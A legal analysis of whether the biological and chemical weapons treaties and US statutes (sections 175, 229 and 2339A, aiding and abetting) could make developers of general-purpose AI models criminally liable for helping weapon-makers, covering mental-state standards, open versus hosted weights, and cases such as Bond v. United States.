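# Could existing biological and chemical weapons statutes reach the developers of general-purpose AI models?

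## What do the weapons conventions require countries to make a crime?

Two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and almost every country has joined both. Only governments can join, but private individuals can also make these weapons, so both conventions require governments to act against those who do. Governments have mostly done this by passing national criminal laws, known as implementing statutes. Many of these laws also have an assistance clause, which punishes people who help a weapon-maker.

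Legislatures wrote most of these laws before any computer program could answer expert questions in chemistry and biology. If a program that a company now offers to the public helped somebody make a weapon, a prosecutor might wonder whether the laws' assistance clauses cover the company. That depends on what the company did, what it knew, and the wording of each statute, which comes largely from the treaties.

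### Whom a state may not help

The biological convention came into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 members, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it. Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies. The article also covers weapons, equipment and delivery devices designed to use them for hostile ends. It does not mention use, but members have affirmed at their review conferences that hostile use is also a violation.

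Article III deals with helping others. Members may not transfer the prohibited items "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase wide enough for a terrorist group or a single person. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire the items, but for this kind of help the article specifies who the others are: "any State, group of States or international organisations". A government that coached a terrorist cell in making a toxin, without handing over any material, would fall outside the plain words of the assistance rule. (Its duty to prevent such things at home might still catch it.)

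UNODA (2023), a guide for officials who draft national laws, interprets the transfer rule broadly, to cover movements within a country as well as across borders, and intangible as well as physical transfers. But the items a state may not transfer are agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, so advice on how to produce one of them is more naturally treated as assistance.

Article I(1)(d) of the chemical convention forbids a member to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits (*CWC Treaty, Article I*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). "Anyone" includes a company, a cult or an individual. The biological convention forbids assistance with manufacture and acquisition, and the chemical convention also forbids assistance with use, transfer, stockpiling and military preparations. The chemical convention came into force on 29 April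 1997, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that tracks arms treaties, counts 193 ratifications.

### From treaty to criminal law

These articles are promises between states, so a prosecutor still needs a domestic offence to charge. In monist countries a ratified treaty becomes national law automatically, while in dualist countries the legislature must first pass an act. UNODA argues that this distinction makes no difference for the biological convention. The treaty contains no penalties and names no authority to enforce it, so every member has to adopt its own measures.

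Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities that Article I covers, on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. UNODA says this duty had no direct precedent in earlier arms limitation treaties. But Article IV does not use the word "crime" or mention assistance. Assistance comes in only because several review conferences have called on members to implement Article III as well. UNODA's guide recommends criminal offences for both articles, and its suggested assistance offence omits Article III's list of states and organisations, so it would also cover helping a private person. The guide has no formal status, though, and a country that punished the makers of biological weapons but left their helpers to its general criminal law could fairly argue that it had kept to the letter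 of the convention.

The chemical convention gives countries much less discretion. Article VII, which the same US government site reproduces as *CWC Treaty, Article VII*, requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) from doing anything the convention prohibits a state from doing, and to enact penal legislation for this purpose. Because Article I prohibits states from assisting anyone, in any way, with a chemical weapon, each member must have a law that forbids companies on its territory to do so. Members must also legislate for conduct abroad, but only by nationals who are natural persons, so the convention does not require a country to apply its law to what its companies do elsewhere.

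The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, has helped legislators turn the treaty's prohibitions into national law. An OPCW paper on penal legislation reproduces model wording that copies Article I almost verbatim but replaces "Each State Party" with "No person shall". The OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, makes the same substitution clause by clause. The OPCW paper also notes that penal legislation may carry either criminal or administrative sanctions, so the treaty does not strictly require prison. India attached the treaty's text to its act of 2000. In the version that India's National Authority for the CWC publishes, Article I is in a schedule of provisions that "shall have the force of law".

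The biological offences can be harder to find. VERTIC, a London research group, surveyed the laws of 131 members. Its 2016 analysis, which UNODA quotes, found that civil-law countries tended to amend their penal codes and common-law countries tended to pass a separate act. Others had put the offences into laws on firearms and explosives, weapons of mass destruction generally, or terrorism.

Neither convention specifies the state of mind that makes a helper guilty, so national legislatures had to choose a standard, and they did not all choose the same one.

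### Resolution 1540

The restricted list in Article III seemed a more serious problem once governments began to worry about terrorists acquiring these weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by a disarmament group, traces the remedy to a 2003 speech to the UN General Assembly, in which President George W. Bush announced that the United States would seek a resolution to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction by private actors. The five permanent members of the Security Council argued over a draft for months before the other members saw it. The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its decisions bind every UN member, including the few that have not joined the conventions.

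Paragraph 2 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts and anyone who takes part as an accomplice, assists or provides finance. States must therefore prohibit private help to private makers of biological weapons, which Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention does not require.

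The resolution defines a "non-State actor" as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The drafters were thinking of terrorists and traffickers, but the definition also covers an AI company if its conduct falls within the resolution's scope. Paragraph 2 leaves much to states: their laws are to follow "national procedures", and it does not use the word "criminal" (which appears in paragraph 3, on export controls, where states may choose between criminal and civil penalties). *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats the resolution as one layer of a larger system. The convention sets the basic duties, and the resolution adds legal force to some of them. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, supplies lists of items to control.

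### When a chemical is a weapon

All of these prohibitions depend on what counts as a weapon, which the drafters defined by intended use rather than by a list of substances. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* includes it among the choking agents, gases that injure the lungs until they fill with fluid. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is not a chemical weapon, but it becomes one in the hands of somebody who means to open it in a crowded room.

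Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for producing one), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activity; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The holder must therefore have a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity of the chemical must fit it. Several tonnes of chlorine fit the needs of a city water supply, but not those of a man with a garden pool, even if he says the chlorine is only for the pool.

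Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The biological convention's phrase about types and quantities is a version of it, and UNODA notes that it keeps the treaty relevant to agents not yet discovered.

A general-purpose AI model is not a germ or a chemical. On an ordinary reading it is not weapons equipment either, because both conventions cover equipment only if somebody designed it for weapons use. A developer could therefore hardly commit the offence of making or possessing a weapon simply by building a model. Assistance is the more plausible charge, but the general purpose criterion makes it harder to prosecute. Under that criterion, the holder's purpose is what turns a chemical into a weapon, so a helper can see everything the holder does and still not know that a crime is under way. For example, the same advice on storing chlorine safely could help a water engineer or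 a poisoner.

### Conduct, state of mind and helpers

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, and the prosecution has to prove each one. Conduct is what the accused did, such as making, selling or assisting. The mental element is what the accused had in mind at the time. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on, has four degrees of it: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

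Suppose a dealer sells chlorine to a man who then gasses a crowd. The dealer acts with purpose if he wants the attack to happen. He acts knowingly if he is aware of the customer's plan, even if he does not care about it and has no idea that the sale is illegal. He is reckless if he sees a serious risk of an attack and sells the chlorine anyway without good reason. He is negligent if he does not notice the risk but any reasonable dealer would have. US courts also treat a dealer as knowing if he believes the customer is probably planning an attack and deliberately avoids finding out, which is called wilful blindness.

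A statute that requires purpose will miss nearly every commercial supplier, including careless ones that a recklessness standard could reach. AI developers are hard to place under these standards because a developer with millions of users may be fairly sure that a few of them want a weapon without knowing which ones. Much of the legal problem is whether this statistical certainty counts as knowledge, recklessness or neither.

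In the chlorine example, the customer who releases the gas is the principal offender and the dealer is a helper. In most countries, the general criminal law on aiding and abetting makes an intentional helper guilty of the principal offender's crime. It normally applies only if there is such a crime, so if the customer loses interest and makes nothing, the dealer may not be guilty of abetting. An assistance clause can make the help an offence in its own right. Depending on its wording, it may apply even if the customer fails, and it may require a less culpable state of mind. Which rule applies could decide the case against a company that does not want anyone hurt.

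### Hosted access and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. One model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their questions there, so the developer can monitor questions, filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer can neither see what they do nor recall the copies. In either case, it takes evidence to establish a model's uplift, meaning how much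 it improves a person's ability to make a weapon compared with working without it.

A developer that offers hosted access provides a continuing service, so it may learn something about a particular user and keep answering that user. A developer that publishes weights acts once, usually before any particular weapon-maker has appeared, and may never learn that the weapon-maker exists. A developer that publishes weights therefore has less control over the harm and, quite possibly, less of the knowledge that a prosecutor would have to prove.

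To charge a developer, a prosecutor would have to show that releasing or running a model is conduct the statute punishes. The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer had the knowledge or intent the statute requires, including what it actually knew about the help its model could give. The answers may vary by country, since British or German law might reach further than American law, and the developer and the weapon-maker might be subject to different laws. Courts have heard cases that offer some guidance, against sellers of dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and weapons uses), publishers of dangerous information, exporters of controlled technology, and makers of general-purpose tools that criminals misused. The result may also depend on how the model was released. A company that keeps serving a user it has reason to suspect is in a very different position from one that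 published its weights a year before the crime.

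## What conduct do the US biological and chemical weapons statutes punish?

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1990, covers biological weapons, and section 229, from 1998, covers chemical weapons. Section 2339A, a counter-terrorism provision in the same title, punishes people who supply money, goods or services for any of a long list of crimes, including those in sections 175 and 229.

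A company can commit any of these offences. Section 229 applies to any "person", which the chapter defines to include corporations. Sections 175 and 2339A apply to "whoever", which the Dictionary Act (a set of default definitions for federal statutes) extends to companies.

### Section 175: germs and toxins

Section 175(a) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess "any biological agent, toxin, or delivery system for use as a weapon". It also punishes knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization to do so", and attempting, threatening or conspiring to do the same. The maximum sentence is life. Section 175(a) does not list use among the prohibited acts, but a separate offence, section 2332a, covers the use of weapons of mass destruction.

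The phrase "for use as a weapon" covers agents that few people would call weapons. The 1990 version of the statute excluded work done for peaceful purposes from the phrase. Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the phrase has included developing or possessing an agent for anything "other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". A farmer who grows a germ to kill a neighbour's cattle therefore has it for use as a weapon.

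The 2001 act also added section 175(b), which makes it a crime to knowingly possess an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The maximum sentence is ten years. The offence applies the general purpose criterion to possession, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any plan to attack. But section 175(b) has no assistance clause of its own, and the clause in 175(a) covers only the conduct listed there. Someone who helps an organisation keep a quantity of toxin it cannot explain is therefore not liable under that clause unless the prosecutor shows that the organisation held the toxin for a purpose that was not peaceful.

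Congress added a note to the 1990 act saying that it did not intend to restrict "peaceful scientific research or development". An AI developer would quote this in its defence. The note would support a narrow reading of the act in a doubtful case, but would do little to protect a company that knew it was helping a weapons project.

### Section 229: chemicals

In the U.S. Code, section 229(a)(1) makes it unlawful to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer "directly or indirectly", receive, stockpile, retain, own, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. Section 229(a)(2) makes it unlawful to knowingly "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to violate paragraph (1), or to attempt or conspire to violate it.

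The chapter's *Definitions* follow the treaty closely. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by acting on life processes. The definitions also cover precursors used at any stage of production, and the general purpose criterion applies to both kinds of chemical. So someone who buys a first precursor in order to poison a crowd has already acquired a chemical weapon.

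The penalty is a fine, or prison for any term of years, or both. If the offender's action results in a death, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. A court cannot imprison a company, but under the general federal fines statute it can fine one up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The government also has remedies that do not require a conviction. It can sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation of section 229, which it has to prove only on the balance of probabilities. The president can suspend a violator's right to export goods and technology, which might hurt a large AI company more than the fine would. Courts can issue injunctions under both weapons chapters, so the government could in principle ask a judge to stop a developer's assistance without prosecuting anyone.

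### Could a model itself be a weapon?

A prosecutor might try to avoid the assistance clauses by arguing that the model, or something it produced, is itself the forbidden item. The developer would then be the principal offender, and the case would not depend on a second person's crime. The treaties' wording leaves little room for this argument, and the US definitions leave only slightly more.

Under section 178 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a biological agent is a microorganism, an infectious substance, or a natural, engineered or synthesised component of one, capable of causing death, disease or some other listed harm. A toxin is the toxic material or product of a living thing, or a recombinant or synthesised molecule. These are all physical substances, whereas a model's weights are numbers and its answers are text. The closest a model comes to producing a component is writing out a genetic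 sequence, which only describes a molecule and cannot itself cause disease. If someone has a laboratory make the DNA, that DNA might be a component, and the person who ordered it might possess a biological agent.

The smallpox offence is a slightly harder case. Section 175c of the U.S. Code covers variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and any derivative of its major strain that contains more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of the major or minor strain. An aggressive prosecutor could argue that a data file "contains" the sequence and so counts as a derivative. But a derivative of a virus is most naturally biological material, and the broader reading would expose any researcher who kept such a file to a minimum sentence of 25 years. No court appears to have adopted that reading.

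The statutes, like the treaties, apply a design test to devices and equipment, and a general-purpose model fails it. A biological delivery system must be "specifically designed to deliver or disseminate" an agent, toxin or carrier, unless it is itself a living organism or molecule that carries the agent. The chemical definition sets a similar test for munitions, devices and equipment.

A model's output might come closer. If a user has a model write control software for a particular device that releases gas, the software would be specifically designed for that device, and a prosecutor could call it equipment. No court appears to have decided whether software alone counts. Even if it does, the user requested the program and knew its purpose, while the company probably didn't know about the request or the purpose.

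AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, raise a further difficulty. If an agent running on a company's servers orders a precursor for a poisoner, it has taken part in acquiring a chemical weapon. *Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, describes such systems as blurring the line between a tool and an independent actor. It also argues that their unpredictability may protect developers from primary liability, because the law usually requires the defendant to have acted knowingly or wilfully. Section 229 defines a person to include individuals, companies and governments but not software, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company or its staff had the required knowledge.

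### Helping an organisation, helping a person

The two assistance clauses differ most in whom the developer must have helped. The clause in section 229(a)(2) covers help to anyone, while the one in section 175(a) covers only help to a foreign state or an organisation. Section 18 of Title 18 defines "organization", for the whole title, as "a person other than an individual", and Congress enacted that definition in 1986, four years before the biological offence. The section 175(a) clause therefore does not cover help to a lone individual making a toxin at home, even if the help was extensive and the helper fully understood the plan.

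Congress used the phrase "a foreign state or any organization" in the original 1990 act and has kept it through several amendments to the section. The drafters were most likely working from Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, and they widened its "international organisation" to any organization without extending it to individuals.

It is less clear how loose a group can be and still count. The commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2008 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* lists associations and unincorporated organisations alongside corporations, unions and governments. A cult or a terrorist cell with members and a leader should qualify, but two friends with a shared plan might not. Federal racketeering law expressly covers a group of people merely "associated in fact", but section 18 has no such words. If a member of a group used a model from a personal account,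 the prosecutor would have to prove that the member was acting for the group, and probably that the developer knew there was a group.

The clause's omission of individuals matters for AI because many people worry about individuals who could not have made a weapon without a model's help. Such help can still be a crime under the general aiding and abetting statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, which applies whether the principal offender is a person or an organisation, although it sets a stricter test for the helper's state of mind. A defence lawyer could argue that by naming only states and organisations, Congress meant to exempt those who help individuals. That argument seems weak, since nothing in section 175 displaces the general rule, and a more natural reading is that Congress wanted an additional offence for the help it feared most. A helper who agrees with the individual to make the weapon is also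 guilty of conspiracy.

### Material support

Section 2339A goes further towards closing the gap. According to the U.S. Code, anyone who provides "material support or resources" commits an offence if they know or intend that somebody will use the support to prepare for or carry out a listed crime. The maximum is 15 years, or life if anybody dies. Despite the section's heading, "Providing material support to terrorists", the offence does not require the recipient to be a terrorist or to belong to any group. What matters is the crime the support is for, so helping a lone toxin-maker can qualify. The list also names section 175 without singling out a subsection, so it should extend to support for the possession offence in 175(b), which the assistance clause omits. (The better-known section 2339B is different, because it concerns support for foreign organisations that the government has designated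 as terrorist.)

The definition of support covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", except medicine and religious materials. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress adopted this general wording in 2004, the old list of specific forms of support became a set of examples. Hosted access to a model looks like a service, and downloadable weights look like intangible property.

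Two of the examples fit a chatbot fairly well. "Training" means teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A model that explains how infections spread gives general knowledge, but one that coaches a user through a laboratory technique is closer to teaching a skill. The developer could object that it designed the model to talk about everything, not to teach that skill. The prosecutor would then turn to "expert advice or assistance", defined as advice or assistance "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". This definition has no exception for general knowledge and does not require the expert to be human. If neither example fitted, "service" would probably still apply.

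Section 2339A covers the widest range of help of the three provisions, but the words "knowing or intending" make it difficult for prosecutors to use. Another offence, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), punishes some teaching about weapons of mass destruction and raises its own free-speech questions.

| Route | Whom the defendant must have helped | What counts as help | Must the weapons offence take place? | Maximum prison sentence |
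|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a), assistance clause | A foreign state or an organisation | Any knowing assistance | Unsettled, but the section also covers attempts | Life |
| Section 229(a)(2) | Any person | Assistance or inducement "in any way" | Unsettled | Any term of years; life or death if somebody dies |
| Section 2339A | Anyone, if the support is for a listed crime | Property or services, including training and expert advice | No, preparation is enough | 15 years; life if somebody dies |
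| Aiding and abetting, 18 U.S.C. 2 | Whoever commits the federal crime | Any intentional help | Yes, or at least an attempt | Same as for the principal offender |

### How much help is enough?

Neither weapons statute sets a minimum amount of help. The words "in any way" in section 229(a)(2) suggest that Congress did not want courts to distinguish between kinds of help, so advice should count as well as equipment. On complicity generally, the Supreme Court repeated the common-law position in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that the amount of help does not matter as long as the helper did something to aid the crime. A single useful answer from a model could therefore be enough, if the developer had the necessary state of mind.

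In practice, though, courts use the nature of the help as evidence of that state of mind, and a service that treats all its customers alike is in a much better position. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Several executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx shipped parcels for online pharmacies that it had allegedly been warned were illegal, but it handled them like any other parcels. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide finds the same distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under anti-terrorism law. The Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires taking a conscious and culpable part in the wrongdoing, and that providing generic services that terrorists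 misused was not enough.

The developer of a general-purpose model has something in common with both FedEx and Backpage. It offers the same product to everyone, as FedEx did, but the product adapts to each user. Over several weeks, a hosted model might suggest corrections to one person's failed experiments, giving help as specific as a human accomplice could. A prosecutor would compare this with the coaching at Backpage. The defence would answer that Backpage's employees did the coaching themselves and knew what it was for, while nobody at the AI company had read the conversation. Under current law the defence has the stronger argument, at least until someone at the company reads the conversation.

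When a model's weights are open, any tailoring happens on the user's machine after release. A prosecutor would have to treat publishing the weights as the assistance. The words "in any way" permit this, but it is very different from the usual case of one person helping another.

### Help that was available elsewhere

None of the statutes excuses help because the recipient could have found it somewhere else, and the law of complicity has long rejected that excuse. The uplift argument that developers often make, that a model's answers repeat what is already in textbooks or on the internet, is therefore a weaker defence than it might seem. In *State v. Tally*, an Alabama case of 1894, a judge sent a telegram to stop an operator from delivering a warning to a man whose pursuers meant to kill him. The pursuers killed him, and might have done so even if the warning had arrived. The court held that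 the judge's help did not have to make the difference, as long as it made the killing easier.

By that standard, a model that collects scattered public information and explains it clearly has helped the weapon-maker by saving time and preventing mistakes. The Congressional Research Service describes a related argument about money, that a donation for harmless purposes frees an equal sum for terrorism. That argument applies better to support for an organisation than to section 2339A, which requires the support itself to be for the listed crime. But it shows that Congress thought support could include things a terrorist could have obtained anyway.

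Low uplift could still matter in other ways. An answer too wrong or too vague to make anything easier may not count as assistance. Evidence that a model added little would also make it harder to prove that the developer knew it was helping. Low uplift could affect the sentence too. In the drug case *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that death "results" from a drug only if the victim would have lived without it, at least where the drug could not have killed on its own. Sections 229A and 2339A also raise the penalty when a death results. If a court read them the same way, a developer could argue that the attacker would have killed the same people using information from a library book. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in a weapons case.

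### Does the weapon-maker have to succeed?

A person can violate either statute without building a working weapon. Both statutes cover development and acquisition, and under section 229 a precursor bought for a forbidden purpose is already a chemical weapon. Many failed plots will therefore include a completed offence that somebody could have assisted.

The difficult case is a user who obtains detailed advice and then does nothing. Section 229(a)(2) punishes assisting a person "to violate" paragraph (1), the principal offence, and it is unclear whether one can assist a violation that never happens. The provision's language on attempting or conspiring is also ambiguous. It may create separate offences of attempt and conspiracy, which is the reading in the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), or it may extend the assistance offence to people who help with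 an attempt. On either reading, it refers to attempts to violate paragraph (1), not attempts to assist.

Section 175(a) is a little wider here because it covers anyone who "attempts, threatens, or conspires to do the same", and the same report takes "the same" to include assisting. A person who tried to help a terrorist group make a toxin could therefore be guilty even if their advice turned out to be useless. This would matter for a developer only if it had meant to help, since an attempt requires intent.

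Section 2339A has the lowest threshold of these provisions. It covers support for use "in preparation for" a listed crime, even if the crime never takes place. It also punishes attempts to provide support, so someone who tried to support an undercover agent posing as a weapon-maker could be prosecuted. No federal court appears to have applied any of these provisions to an AI developer, so how they apply to a model's release has to be inferred from their wording.

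### Bond v. United States

The most important decision on these statutes is the Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (June 2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. She stole one toxic chemical from her employer, bought another on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. The friend could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept the right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

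All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but disagreed about why. On a literal reading Bond was plainly guilty, since her chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, declined to read the statute literally. He noted that on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. States normally deal with local assaults, and the Court would not assume that Congress had taken over that job without a clear statement, which it did not find in section 229. It also relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which it said depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use.

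Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the statute was perfectly clear and the majority had invented its reading. He would have reversed because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish Bond's conduct. The majority did not decide that question, and it did not consider whether Congress's power over interstate commerce would support the statute, because the government had given up that argument. A company that offers a model nationwide would have trouble raising Scalia's constitutional objection, since the government could rely on the commerce power.

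*Bond* directly protects AI developers in small cases. If a user asks a chatbot how to give a rival a rash, the user has probably not committed a chemical weapons offence, in which case the developer cannot have assisted one. The decision protects developers much less where a user plans a mass poisoning. The Court said that Bond's own chemicals might be chemical weapons if somebody used them to poison a city's water supply, and noted that most earlier prosecutions involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances. Lower courts have since kept the decision within those limits. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the section 229 conviction of an Arizona man who had released chlorine gas outside a former customer's home.

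The indirect effect of *Bond v. United States* may be larger than its direct effect. The majority found ambiguity in a definition that looked clear, partly because the literal reading was improbably broad and partly because the penalties were so severe. A developer could make the same argument about the words "assist ... in any way, any person", which, read literally, cover the company that supplied the weapon-maker's electricity, if it knew enough. But the Court called its analysis limited and the case unusual, and its main concern was the balance between federal and state power. That concern mostly would not carry over to an AI case, because releasing a model to millions of people in every state is not a local crime that Pennsylvania can handle by itself. The arguments from breadth and severe penalties would carry over, but it is unclear whether they would be enough on their own.

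Scalia's opinion raises the separate problem of fair notice, the rule that a criminal law must let an ordinary person know what it forbids. He complained that after the majority's decision people would have to weigh all the circumstances to know whether their conduct was a felony, and he called the revised statute "broad and unintelligible". A developer in the first prosecution of its kind would make a similar complaint. It could also cite *United States v. Lanier* (1997), in which the Supreme Court said that courts may not apply a new interpretation of a criminal statute to conduct unless the statute or earlier decisions had fairly shown that the statute covered it.

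However, novelty alone is not a defence, because *Lanier* also held that the government does not need an earlier case with the same facts if the law made the illegality reasonably clear. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court rejected a claim that "training", "service" and "expert advice or assistance" were too vague as applied to a group that wanted to advise designated terrorist organisations, and section 2339A uses the same terms. The strength of the notice argument therefore depends on what the developer did. A company that kept answering questions after learning that a user was making a nerve agent could hardly claim that the words "assist in any way" gave it no warning, but the claim would be much stronger from a company that published a general-purpose model and learned of the weapon from the news.

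## What must a developer know or intend under US law?

A developer can know several things about the misuse of its model, and the law may treat them differently. It may know that a few of its millions of users are probably trying to make a weapon, or that one particular user is. It may still not know whether the model is helping that user, because the safeguards may be refusing all his requests. It may also know from its own tests that the model gives useful help, but not know who is asking for it.

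Nearly every developer of a capable model knows that somebody may misuse it. If knowing that were enough, releasing the model would become a crime as soon as one user started making a weapon. Few developers will ever know that they are helping a particular weapon-maker. The assistance clauses cover almost any kind of help, so a developer's exposure depends mostly on which kind of knowledge the prosecutor has to prove.

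### What "knowingly" requires

Both assistance clauses use the word "knowingly". In section 175(a) of the U.S. Code, it appears before the list of prohibited weapons activities and again before "assists". In section 229(a), it appears once, before the paragraphs on weapons activities and assistance, and applies to both. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that "knowingly" ordinarily requires knowledge of the facts, not the law, so a developer that had never heard of section 229 could still violate it. Lawyers would argue over which facts the developer had to know.

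A prosecutor who could prove only general awareness would need a broad reading of section 229(a)(2), and the text gives some support for one. It forbids assisting "in any way, any person". A developer that is sure some user will get help with a nerve agent arguably knows that it is assisting "any person", and the text does not require it to know which one. Congress also chose "knowingly" over "intentionally". The prosecutor would add that the clause would be redundant if it covered only people who mean to help, because the general law on aiding and abetting already covers them.

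The redundancy argument has two weaknesses. The clause may already add to the law by making help an offence even when no weapons crime follows. And even if Congress meant to lower the standard from intent to knowledge, general awareness would not necessarily count as knowledge.

The defence would start with the grammar of section 229, which forbids knowingly assisting a person to violate paragraph (1). In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court applied "knowingly" in an identity theft statute to the whole phrase that followed it, so the government had to prove that a defendant who used false identity numbers knew they belonged to a real person. On the same approach, a developer would have to know that it was helping somebody who was making or acquiring a chemical weapon. It would also have to know that person's purpose, because a chemical is a weapon under the general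 purpose criterion only if its purpose makes it one. Under section 175(a), the developer would presumably also have to know that it was helping a state or an organisation.

The wording of a related offence supports the defence. Section 175b punishes anyone who transfers certain dangerous germs or toxins to a person the sender knows "or has reasonable cause to believe" is not registered to hold them. Congress wrote that lower standard in a 2002 act that also amended section 175, but it left the word "knowingly" in section 175 unchanged.

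Ordinary usage also supports the narrow reading. A contractor who digs a long tunnel can be nearly certain, from accident rates, that a worker will die, but prosecutors do not ordinarily say that he knowingly killed the worker who did. Courts have further reason to prefer the narrow reading because the penalties are severe and the alternative reading is broad, both of which mattered in *Bond*. The narrow reading is probably correct. Under it, the developer would have to know what a particular user is doing and that the model is helping. The developer would not need to want the user to succeed or know the user's name, since an account is particular enough.

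On that reading, a developer that publishes weights is usually not liable, because at release it does not know of any particular person who will use them to make a weapon. Learning of one later does not change what it knew when it acted. But a developer would risk liability if it released a model knowing that a certain group was waiting to use it to make a toxin. It would also risk liability if it still ran the download page, learned that a weapon-maker was about to download the file, and allowed the download, since that would be a new act.

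### Intent under the general law

If no assistance clause applies, for example because the weapon-maker is a lone individual working with a toxin, a prosecutor can use the general law on aiding and abetting. Under section 2 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. Section 2 is not itself a crime, according to *Particular Allegations*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. The government would therefore charge the developer under section 175 or 229 and rely on section 2 to treat it as if it had committed that offence.

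The test has two parts, which Justice Kagan set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). The helper must do something that furthers the offence, and must intend to facilitate it. The help need relate to only one part of the crime, but the intent must cover all of it. Courts usually explain this intent with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Peoni* (1938), that a helper must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A company that dislikes having weapon-makers among its users, and pays people to keep them out, falls well short of that description.

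Section 2(b) also covers anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a federal offence. The revisers explained in their notes that this includes a person who works through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". An AI agent could be such an instrumentality, so prosecutors could use the provision against a user who had an AI agent order a precursor for him. They could not use it against the developer unless the developer had also willed the order.

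### Sugar and morphine

*United States v. Falcone* (1940), the oldest of the Supreme Court's main supplier cases, involved five distributors in upstate New York who sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at 22 illegal stills around Utica. One of them, Alberico, had sold sugar and cans to a distiller eight to ten times, and a witness heard him refuse the man credit because "your business is too risky". A jury convicted all five of conspiring with the distillers, but the appeals court reversed in an opinion by Judge Hand. It assumed that all five knew where their goods were going, and held that a seller of innocent goods does not join the buyer's crime merely by knowing about it.

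The Supreme Court affirmed on a narrower ground. The evidence might have shown that some of the sellers knew about the illegal distilling, but it did not show that they knew the distillers were conspiring with one another, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists. The government had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling, so the Court did not decide whether knowing about it would have been enough to convict them of that, although lawyers sometimes cite *Falcone* as if it had.

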